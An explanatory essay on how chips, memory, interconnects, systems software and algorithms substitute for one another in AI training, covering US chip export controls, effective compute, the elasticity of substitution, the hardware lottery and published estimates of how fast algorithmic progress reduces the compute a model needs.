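# How hardware, software and algorithms substitute for one another in AI progress

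## The layers of AI development and what limits each of them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are produced by training runs. In a training run, which often lasts weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until it predicts its training text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A run uses six layers of technology. Chips do the arithmetic. Memory beside each chip holds the model and supplies it to the arithmetic units, and an interconnect carries data between chips. Systems software turns the model into instructions for the hardware. The top two layers are the algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the method of training it, and the data.

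Up to a point, developers can make up for a shortage in one layer with more effort in another. A laboratory short of chips can write more efficient code or look for a model design that needs less computation. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Where better code or algorithms can replace hardware, rules based on hardware or computation become less effective. These include the restrictions the United States has placed on sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and laws that impose requirements on a model based on how much computation went into it.

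### Counting the work

The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute is the total number of these operations, and engineers give the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), usually in trillions, or TFLOPS. For a standard language model a short rule gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4. All parameters are active in a dense model, but only a small fraction are in a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

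The rule can be checked against figures from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes 2,448 billion FLOP per token, and the rule gives 2,430 billion. For DeepSeek-V3, the company's own mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, the paper reports about 250 billion, while the rule gives 222 billion. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, and the compute for that step depends on the length of the text.

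A chip's peak speed is the rate its arithmetic units would reach if they were never idle. The datasheet from NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, lists a peak of 1,979 TFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic for the H100, its leading chip of 2022. But that figure assumes sparsity, where the chip skips zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Ordinary dense arithmetic runs at half that rate, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this lower figure of about 990 TFLOPS.

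Utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak speed used for the model's own arithmetic. To compute it, engineers multiply the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then divide by the peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets a target of more than 40%. Training a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would finish in about 25 days. At 20% they would need about 49 days, the same time 500 H100s would take at 40%.

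### Chips, memory and links

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and AI chips contain special units for it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these units, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Each one multiplied two small matrices and added a third, doing 64 paired multiplications and additions in one clock cycle. Later versions handle larger matrices and shorter number formats. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and the H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. When arithmetic is the bottleneck, these units are busy nearly all the time, and only more chips, faster chips or fewer operations can shorten the run.

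Memory limits a training run through its size and its speed. Size determines whether the model fits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the 70-billion-parameter model at 140 GB in a 16-bit format, and at about 560 GB once training adds the corrections and the running averages behind them. An H100 holds 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the chip. The developer therefore has to spread the model over at least seven chips, before counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

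The other limit is bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, divides peak speed by bandwidth to find how many operations a chip must perform per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. For an H100 using 8-bit numbers, the ratio is about 590. Training usually exceeds the required ratio because the chip uses each parameter it reads on many tokens. Generating an answer for a single user falls far short, at about one operation per byte in a 16-bit format, because the chip must read every parameter again for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates that the bandwidth of Nvidia's older A100 would allow the 70-billion-parameter model about 14 tokens per second. That uses about 2 of the chip's peak 312 TFLOPS, or under 1%. Memory is the bottleneck in this case, so faster arithmetic units would not increase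 the number of tokens per second.

The imbalance has grown. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

Chips that share a model have to exchange intermediate results and corrections throughout the run. Inside a server of eight Nvidia chips, this traffic goes over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. Between servers it goes over a slower network, often InfiniBand. When this interconnect is the bottleneck, chips sit idle until data arrives from the others.

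Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the network limits the speed at which DeepSeek-V3 generates text. They place the model's experts on different chips, so every token must be sent to nine experts and back in each layer. With 32 tokens per chip and a network of 50 GB/s, one such exchange takes about 121 microseconds. Their schedule interleaves two batches, which doubles the time per layer. Over the model's 61 layers, this adds up to 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to 67 tokens per second even if the arithmetic adds no delay. With links of 900 GB/s, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second, though they call this figure purely theoretical.

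Slow links also reduce the processing capacity left for arithmetic. During training, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of the processor clusters on each H800 chip to moving data. The H100, a close relative, has 132 such clusters, according to Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on computing hardware.

### How much systems software can hide

Two teams with identical machines can get very different speeds out of them. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that with transistors close to their smallest practical size, the best prospects for faster computing lie in software, algorithms and hardware architecture. Its worked example is multiplying two matrices. The figures below come from a teaching version of that example in course slides by FastCode (2024). *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, uses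 the same figures. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so multiplying them takes about 137 billion operations, and the processor is the same throughout.

| Version of the program | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous step | Total gain | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 9× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 18× | 0.014% |
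| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 118× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 385× | 0.3% |
| Loops in parallel | 3.04 | 18× | 6,921× | 5.4% |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3× | 16,197× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,272× | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 53,292× | 41.7% |

Together, the changes cut the running time from nearly six hours to less than half a second. According to slides from a course at UC Riverside, Python is an interpreted language, so the computer has to work out what each instruction means while the program runs, whereas a compiler translates C into machine code beforehand. Reordering the loops leaves the arithmetic unchanged but lets the processor read numbers that are next to each other in memory instead of jumping around. The parallel versions use the processor's other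 cores, and divide-and-conquer splits the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the processor's fast memory. A vector instruction handles several numbers at once. Intel's professional library does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, slightly slower than the last version.

AI developers already have most of the total gain, because they start near the bottom of the table. The usual frameworks pass matrix multiplications to tuned libraries like Intel's instead of running them as plain Python loops. A team whose code already runs at 40% of the hardware's peak speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better code, unless it moves to a shorter number format with a higher peak.

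Wider gaps between actual and peak speed remain in operations that have had less attention. On a cluster of 16 Nvidia chips, Liu measured 12.6 GB/s for the all-to-all exchange that mixture-of-experts models depend on when he used Nvidia's standard communication library. DeepSeek's specialised library came close to the full speed of the same network. For 8-bit matrix multiplication, where tuned code already existed, he measured 89% of peak. These results come from one cluster and a single-author preprint, but it is plausible that software limits performance most when an operation is new. An engineer who looks only at the hardware would mistake this kind of software problem for a slow network and buy a faster one.

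### Algorithms and data

Systems software changes how fast a machine performs a given set of operations, while algorithms change which operations it has to perform. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth of the training compute per token that the dense Llama model needs. They judge the performance of such models comparable or better, though they are not neutral because they developed one. Researchers count such savings as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

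This saving in arithmetic can increase the demand for memory and for links between chips. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but all of them must be held in memory. At one byte each, the full set would not fit in the memory of eight H100s. Tokens also have to travel between the chips that hold the experts, which led to the 67-tokens-per-second ceiling.

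An algorithmic bottleneck is hard to see because every chip may be busy even when the run yields less capability per operation than a better method would. The shortfall becomes visible only when somebody finds that method. A shortage of data is easier to spot, because D in the formula stops growing when the developer runs out of good text. Spare chips are then of limited help, since training on the same text again adds less with each repetition.

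### What US export controls measure, and two chips made to fit them

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met both of two conditions, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. The first was a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, which is the chip's dense peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a link speed of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. The H100 has a processing performance of about 15,800 and 900 GB/s of NVLink, so the rule covered it. A 2023 revision tightened the limits. The January 2025 criteria combine processing performance with performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area, and don't include link speed. Neither measure accounts for the size or speed of the memory on a finished AI chip, although separate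 limits cover HBM sold on its own.

Nvidia designed the H800 for the rule of 2022 and the H20 for the revision.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense (TFLOPS) | 990 | 990 | 148 |
| 8-bit speed, dense (TFLOPS) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 (trade reports) |
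| Operations per byte needed to stay busy, 8-bit | 590 | 590 | 74 |

The speeds and memory figures come from Liu and from Nvidia's H100 datasheet, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) also puts the H20 at about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H20's link speed is less well documented than the other figures.

The H800 is an H100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Zhao and colleagues report this cut, and *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on atomic simulation, confirms it in describing an H800 cluster. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific computing but hardly at all for language models. In theory, a thousand H800s would still finish the 25-day training run in 25 days, provided the developer can keep the slower links from delaying the computation.

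With the H20, Nvidia reduced arithmetic performance instead. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Nvidia had placed the chip right at the limits for both peak performance and performance density. Its processing performance is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower band of the January 2025 criteria starts. On a die the size of the H100's, its density would be about 2.9, under a limit of 3.2. A thousand H20s would need about 164 days for the same run.

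When a model is writing answers, though, the H20's larger and faster memory matters more than its slow arithmetic. Liu calculates that if a DeepSeek-type model on H20s produced text for 64 requests at once and used 80% of the memory bandwidth, the arithmetic units would be only 12% busy.

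## When one input can replace another

A developer who has to train on H20s, at about 15% of the H100's speed, can make up the difference with 6.7 times as many chips, or with a method that reaches the same result in 6.7 times fewer operations. Effective compute puts both remedies on one scale:

E = A × C

Here C is physical compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a chosen baseline. If A is 2, the developer needs half as many operations as with the baseline method to reach the same performance. The 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from the 25-day run on a thousand H100s would then count as 1.68 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute.

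### What the formula assumes

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used effective compute to show gains from hardware and from algorithms on a single graph. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates effective compute from the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute. It multiplies the parameter count N and the token count D each by its own factor, which grows exponentially with the calendar year. A model trained with this year's methods then performs like a larger model trained on more text with the old methods. A, the algorithmic multiplier on compute, is the product of the two factors, so if each factor doubles every two years, A doubles every year.

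In this formula A doesn't depend on C, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model should also halve it for a very large one. Many methods don't work that way. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical innovation that saves a factor of 2 in a model with 10⁵ parameters and a factor of 10 in one with 10¹⁵. Ho and colleagues caution that they found no compelling evidence that an extremely small model could match a much larger one, even with every modern improvement.

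A also depends on what the researcher measures and which baseline they use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls effective compute a relative metric because it depends on the chosen measure of performance, such as the model's error in predicting unseen text. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), when gains depend on scale, progress can look unlimited against one baseline algorithm and nonexistent against another.

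Faster systems software raises C and leaves A unchanged, because the same chips complete more operations in a month. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) similarly distinguishes "logical compute", the work on the model's side, from the time, power, hardware and engineering that go into delivering it. A laboratory that doubles its utilisation therefore doubles C, and it would count the gain twice if it also doubled A.

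*GATE* also points out that better algorithms raise the output of every chip a developer already owns, while better hardware helps only those who buy new chips. A country that can't buy the newest chips therefore misses the hardware gains but can still run better algorithms on all the chips it already has.

### The elasticity of substitution

The formula E = A × C also implies a particular rate of exchange. A developer who loses nine-tenths of its compute can always return to the same E with ten times the algorithmic efficiency, however much compute it has lost before. Economists use a more general function, in which one input can be easier or harder to replace:

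Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is compute and L is the other input, such as researchers' labour. To calculate Y, one raises K and L to the power r, averages them with weights a and 1 − a, and raises the result to the power 1/r. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), whatever the quantities of K and L. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a firm that buys both and minimizes its costs uses about 1% less compute per worker at an elasticity of 1, and about 2% less at an elasticity of 2.

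Suppose that a is 0.5 and that both inputs start at 1, which makes output 1 as well. Then compute falls to a tenth.

| Elasticity | r | Output if the other input stays at 1 | Output if the other input rises to 10 | Other input needed to keep output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0 (as a limit) | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.18 | 0.198 | No amount is enough |

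At an elasticity of 2, the function averages the square roots of the inputs and squares the result. If one input falls from 1 to 0.1, its square root falls to 0.316. The other input's square root must then rise to 1.684 to keep the average at 1, which means that input must rise to about 2.8. At an elasticity of 1, the function becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which here is the square root of the product of the inputs. A tenfold loss in one input then requires a tenfold gain in the other, as in E = A × C.

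At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output from inputs K and L is 1 divided by (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If K is 0.1, the first term is 5. Increasing L shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change the first, so output can't exceed 1/5, or 0.2. Raising L from 1 to 10 increases output only from 0.18 to 0.198.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this function to AI research. The inputs are research compute and the thinking that people or AI systems do. They call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. One of their two estimates is above 1 and the other is below it.

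A single elasticity probably can't describe the whole range. In the example with an elasticity of 2, compute could fall to zero and 4 units of the other input would still keep output at 1. No laboratory can train a model without hardware, so an elasticity above 1 can hold only over part of the range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that one input can stop replacing another. The first is a natural ceiling, such as the chip's peak speed for systems software.

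The second concerns processes whose resource requirements add up. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and researchers reduce the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The whole run still uses 50.5% of the original compute. The arithmetic is the same as in the bottom row of the table, with the unimproved stage in place of scarce compute.

Developers already trade compute for training a model against compute for running it. A model can use extra running compute to produce many candidate answers and pick the best, or to work through more intermediate steps. *GATE* assumes that 10 to 100 times more running compute is worth about 10 times more training compute. But most single techniques can shift the balance by only one or two orders of magnitude, and combinations rarely shift it by more than a few. Beyond that, harder tasks require a larger training run. Because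 the trade still requires compute, it suits a developer who is short of fast training chips but has plenty of chips like the H20, which are better at producing text.

### Catching up and keeping pace

If one laboratory has ten times the compute of another and both become more efficient at the same rate, A is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio of their effective compute. The tenfold gap remains. The smaller laboratory still reaches the larger one's present level once its own efficiency has risen tenfold, which takes about 2.1 years at 3× a year and about 4.9 years at 1.6× a year. Both rates lie within the range of published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. By the time the smaller laboratory gets there, the larger one has ten times as much effective compute as it started with, even if it has bought no more chips.

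To narrow the gap, the smaller laboratory needs a gain that its rival lacks. If it improved 3× a year while the rival improved 1.6×, it would catch up after about 3.7 years. It would have to keep its methods secret throughout, since the rival could otherwise copy them and apply them to ten times as much hardware.

Scale-dependent improvements can widen the gap even when both laboratories use the same methods. If a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at the smaller laboratory's scale and by a factor of 5 at the larger one's, a tenfold gap in hardware becomes an almost 17-fold gap in effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress it measured to improvements of this type.

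Some techniques help mainly with catching up. *GATE* gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can reproduce known capabilities at a much lower cost but adds less to what the best models can do. A may therefore grow faster for a follower than for the leader, and a single figure for effective compute doesn't show this difference.

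*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same two movements in terms of money. In its model, the price of hardware determines how many operations a developer's investment buys, and the algorithms determine what level of performance those operations produce. When either step becomes more efficient, a given performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). A given investment also buys higher performance, including for the developers who invest the most (the *performance effect*).

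The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. To show how the two effects combine, they consider a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the mid-sized company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor has moved well beyond it.

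The leader keeps its advantage only while there is room for performance to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times the compute can hardly do better than anyone else. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues also relax their assumptions to consider two trends that widen the gap. Large investors have raised their spending faster than others, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, published the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Publicly releasing a model's parameters narrows the gap, because people can then use the model without paying to train it.

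A government that restricts chips to stay ahead of a rival can succeed for as long as the gap between them lasts. If its aim is to keep the rival from getting a particular dangerous capability, the policy will work only for a limited time because of the access effect.

### When scarcity leads to invention

The discussion so far has assumed that A grows independently of the supply of chips. The theory of induced innovation drops that assumption. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. On this view, a laboratory that can't get enough chips would put more effort into algorithms that need fewer operations.

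The economist Daron Acemoglu later made this prediction conditional in *Directed Technical Change* (2002), which describes two opposing incentives. Scarcity raises an input's price, which increases the reward for making it more productive, but it also shrinks the market for inventions that work with that input. The elasticity of substitution determines which incentive is stronger. Below 1, the price matters more, and research goes into making the scarce input more productive. Above 1, market size matters more and research shifts to the abundant input, so a laboratory short of chips but with plenty of engineers would look for ways to make its engineers more productive.

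That theory concerns the direction of research, while Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, asks whether scarcity leads to more innovation overall. He calls a technology strongly labour saving if an advance reduces what an additional worker contributes to output, and strongly labour complementary if it increases that contribution. Scarce labour encourages advances of the first type and discourages those of the second. The Habakkuk hypothesis holds that technology advanced faster in the United States than in Britain in the nineteenth century because American labour was scarce. Acemoglu contrasts this with standard growth models, in which more labour speeds up progress.

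The same test works for compute. Suppose a company wants a model that sorts customer complaints and has no use for a better one. Once an efficient method meets that target, another chip adds almost nothing, so the method is compute saving and a shortage of chips encourages people to look for it. Now suppose a frontier laboratory still has much to gain from a stronger model. A method that triples A also triples the effective compute from each additional chip. Unless the value of further effective compute falls steeply, the laboratory with the most chips gains the most from the method and has the strongest reason to look for it.

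A shortage could still change what researchers do in that second case. A laboratory that can't spend its budget on chips might well spend it on efficiency research instead. Neither theory guarantees that the research will find anything, and only evidence can settle whether the chip shortage in China had this effect.

### Cheaper capability and the demand for compute

An efficiency gain reduces the compute needed for a given task, but total compute use can rise. Economists call this a rebound. William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had made coal power worth using in more places.

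Whether a more efficient algorithm increases the use of physical compute depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price and is separate from the elasticity of substitution. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the price of effective compute halves. If each 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1.5%, customers buy 2.8 times as much effective compute. Since each unit now takes half the operations, physical compute rises by 41%. If purchases rise by only 0.5% for each 1%, customers buy 1.4 times as much effective compute, and physical compute falls by 29%. Physical compute rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. In that case, a more efficient method also makes another chip worth more, and a shortage of chips weakens the incentive to develop the method.

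Several features of AI point towards a rebound. Lower costs open up uses that were too expensive before, and developers can put the savings into a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues describe another route, in which better models bring a company more revenue, which it spends on more chips. Pilz and colleagues report that investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, a period when the cost of a given performance fell sharply. These figures are consistent with a rebound but don't establish one, since investment could have risen for other reasons, such as confidence that larger models would work.

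If a developer can't buy more chips at any price, efficiency gains can't lead it to increase its physical compute. They still make the developer more capable, but they also raise the amount it would pay for one more chip, so it loses more from the restriction.

### The hardware lottery

The formulas above treat algorithms and hardware as separate quantities, but an algorithm saves compute only on machines that run it well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced that term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

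Her main example is the neural network, the type of model behind nearly all current AI. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had invented most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. But the ordinary processors of the time carried out instructions mostly one after another and passed data through a narrow channel to memory. Matrix multiplication required more data than that channel could carry quickly, so networks with many layers were impractical. Attempts to build special chips failed because there was no market for them.

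Progress in the 2000s came from graphics processors, chips designed for video games and films that do many simple calculations in parallel. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

In this history, better algorithms could not make up for the wrong hardware, as expected if the elasticity is below 1. But this is only one case, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

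She expects specialised AI chips to make the problem worse. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on AI chips, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Chips that suit transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run.

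Cutting operations can also fail to save time. Researchers can often set many of a network's parameters to zero with little loss of accuracy. Hooker notes that the hardware of 2020 mostly couldn't skip the zeros when they fell in irregular places, and the H100 still skips them only when they follow its two-out-of-four pattern. A method that removes half the operations in an irregular pattern may therefore double the calculated value of A without saving any time.

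Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. But according to Hooker, a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and she cites an estimate that hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years. A developer with no chip designer to work with has to choose algorithms that fit the chips it can get.

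## How fast algorithms reduce the need for compute

In the formula E = A × C, A is the efficiency multiplier, and a developer can make up for missing chips only as fast as A grows. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the published estimates of this growth in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and their error bars range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. A tenfold shortage of compute would take 24 years to make up at 1.1× a year and about five months at 300×.

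Observational studies estimate the rate of algorithmic progress by comparing the release dates, training compute and test results of models that laboratories have already built. In experimental studies, researchers train small models with and without a given improvement, and the results generally suggest slower progress than the observational studies do. Nearly all the estimates concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because laboratories publish little about the compute they spend on later stages.

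### Following the cheapest model

The simplest observational method is to fix a level of performance and record the least compute anyone has needed to reach it at each date. The slope of a line fitted to these records, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly reduction. Hernandez and Brown used this method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute, a reduction of about 1.7× a year.

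The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the chosen level of accuracy. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach several levels of accuracy halved. At 60% accuracy it halved every 7.7 months, and at 88% every 0.67 months, or about 20 days. Over a year, the first rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.9, and the second by a factor of almost 250,000. Few models had reached 88% when the paper came out, so the estimate at that level probably depends on a handful of them.

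Anson Ho gives a similar example from language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. This more likely reflects a difference between the two companies than a month of progress, because a fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety nonprofit, applied the method to language models released from 2023 to 2025. He took most of his compute figures from Epoch AI's database and measured performance with an index that averages ten benchmarks. At five-point intervals on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from about 2× at one score to about 30,000× at another. The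 median was 16×, and an average weighted by his confidence in each line was about 60×. His overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

One critic replied that the result hinged on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score uses compute inefficiently, the next one looks like a bigger algorithmic advance than it is. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable, because its results varied so widely and depended on choices that shouldn't matter much.

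The critic also gave reasons to expect an overestimate. Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and many newer models reason at length before they answer, which takes compute that a count of training compute leaves out. The critic still agreed that 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress, and gave a forecast that implied about 13×.

Scher's figures describe catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute is needed each year to match what another developer has already achieved. They include the help that later developers get from existing models, so they don't show how fast the best models would improve if everyone's compute stayed constant.

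### Fitting one formula to many models

Ho and colleagues fitted their effective-compute formula to data on hundreds of language models, so they did not have to choose a single level of performance. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a saving of 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives their total saving as about 22,000×. That total matches 2.8× a year only if the period is just under ten years; over a full eleven years, it would be 2.5× a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the annual saving runs from 1.5× to 64×.

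This method uses all the models instead of only the record-setters, but it needs stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues warn that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of testing their models over the years, which would look like progress. Their formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given date, which Anson Ho now calls clearly false.

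Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains how selection bias can distort these estimates. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of one calendar year divided by the effect of more training data. If laboratories with weak methods compensate with larger datasets, their models perform worse than the size of the dataset would suggest, so extra data seems to help less than it does. The divisor is then too small, which makes the estimated rate of progress too large.

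Whitfill compares the fitted effect of data, about 0.04, with the effect found in experiments that kept the algorithm fixed. As a first pass, he estimates that the published rate is about nine times too high. The factor applies to the growth rate, so if it held in full, 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×. Anson Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating but adds that the bias could also make the published rate too low.

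*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another study led by Ho, places models that took different tests on one capability scale and then assumes this relationship:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the capability that a model gains from a tenfold increase in compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the yearly saving in compute, in powers of ten. If k were 10 points and b rose by 8 points a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall each year by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3.

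The result is very sensitive to k, which the researchers estimated from only 12 models in Meta's Llama series. Their main estimate is 6× a year, with a range from 2× to 50× across model families. An ordinary regression gives 20×. As a check, they compared individual models of similar capability, as Scher did. These comparisons centred on 10× and ranged from 2× to 400×. The researchers had too few models to test whether the savings depended on the amount of compute.

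### Removing improvements one at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one improvement from a model and measure how much worse it gets. They can hold the data, the test and the amount of tuning constant. They express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase to get the same result without the improvement. If a model needs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a certain error without the improvement and 10¹⁵ with it, the gain is 2×.

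Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such tests for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components for older ones. Most changes made little difference. A newer way of encoding token order multiplied efficiency by 1.44, and a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, multiplied it by 1.67. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

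The gains also didn't multiply. The baseline was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains between the LSTM and a modern transformer predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. For four changes made to the transformer after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×.

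Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model are well matched to one another. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Removing a part therefore makes it look more valuable than it was when it was invented. For the same reason, a forecast that multiplies gains from separate papers will be too high.

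Adding estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total from 7.9× to about 76×. That is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues found.

Ablations cover only the improvements that researchers thought to test, and they can overstate an improvement if the old method was poorly tuned. For example, researchers long considered a simpler optimizer inferior for transformers, until a 2025 study found that the difference was very small with the right settings. Small experiments can also miss gains that appear only in large models.

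### Gains that grow with scale

To look for such gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results at each compute budget:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Loss is the model's error in predicting text, and 1.9 is the estimated part that no model could remove. A is a constant for each design. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute increases, and it was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the removable loss by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

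Because the exponents differ slightly, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute as before to match a transformer whose compute grows tenfold. The transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.4-fold with each such increase. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9× at the easier of two loss targets to 29× at the harder one.

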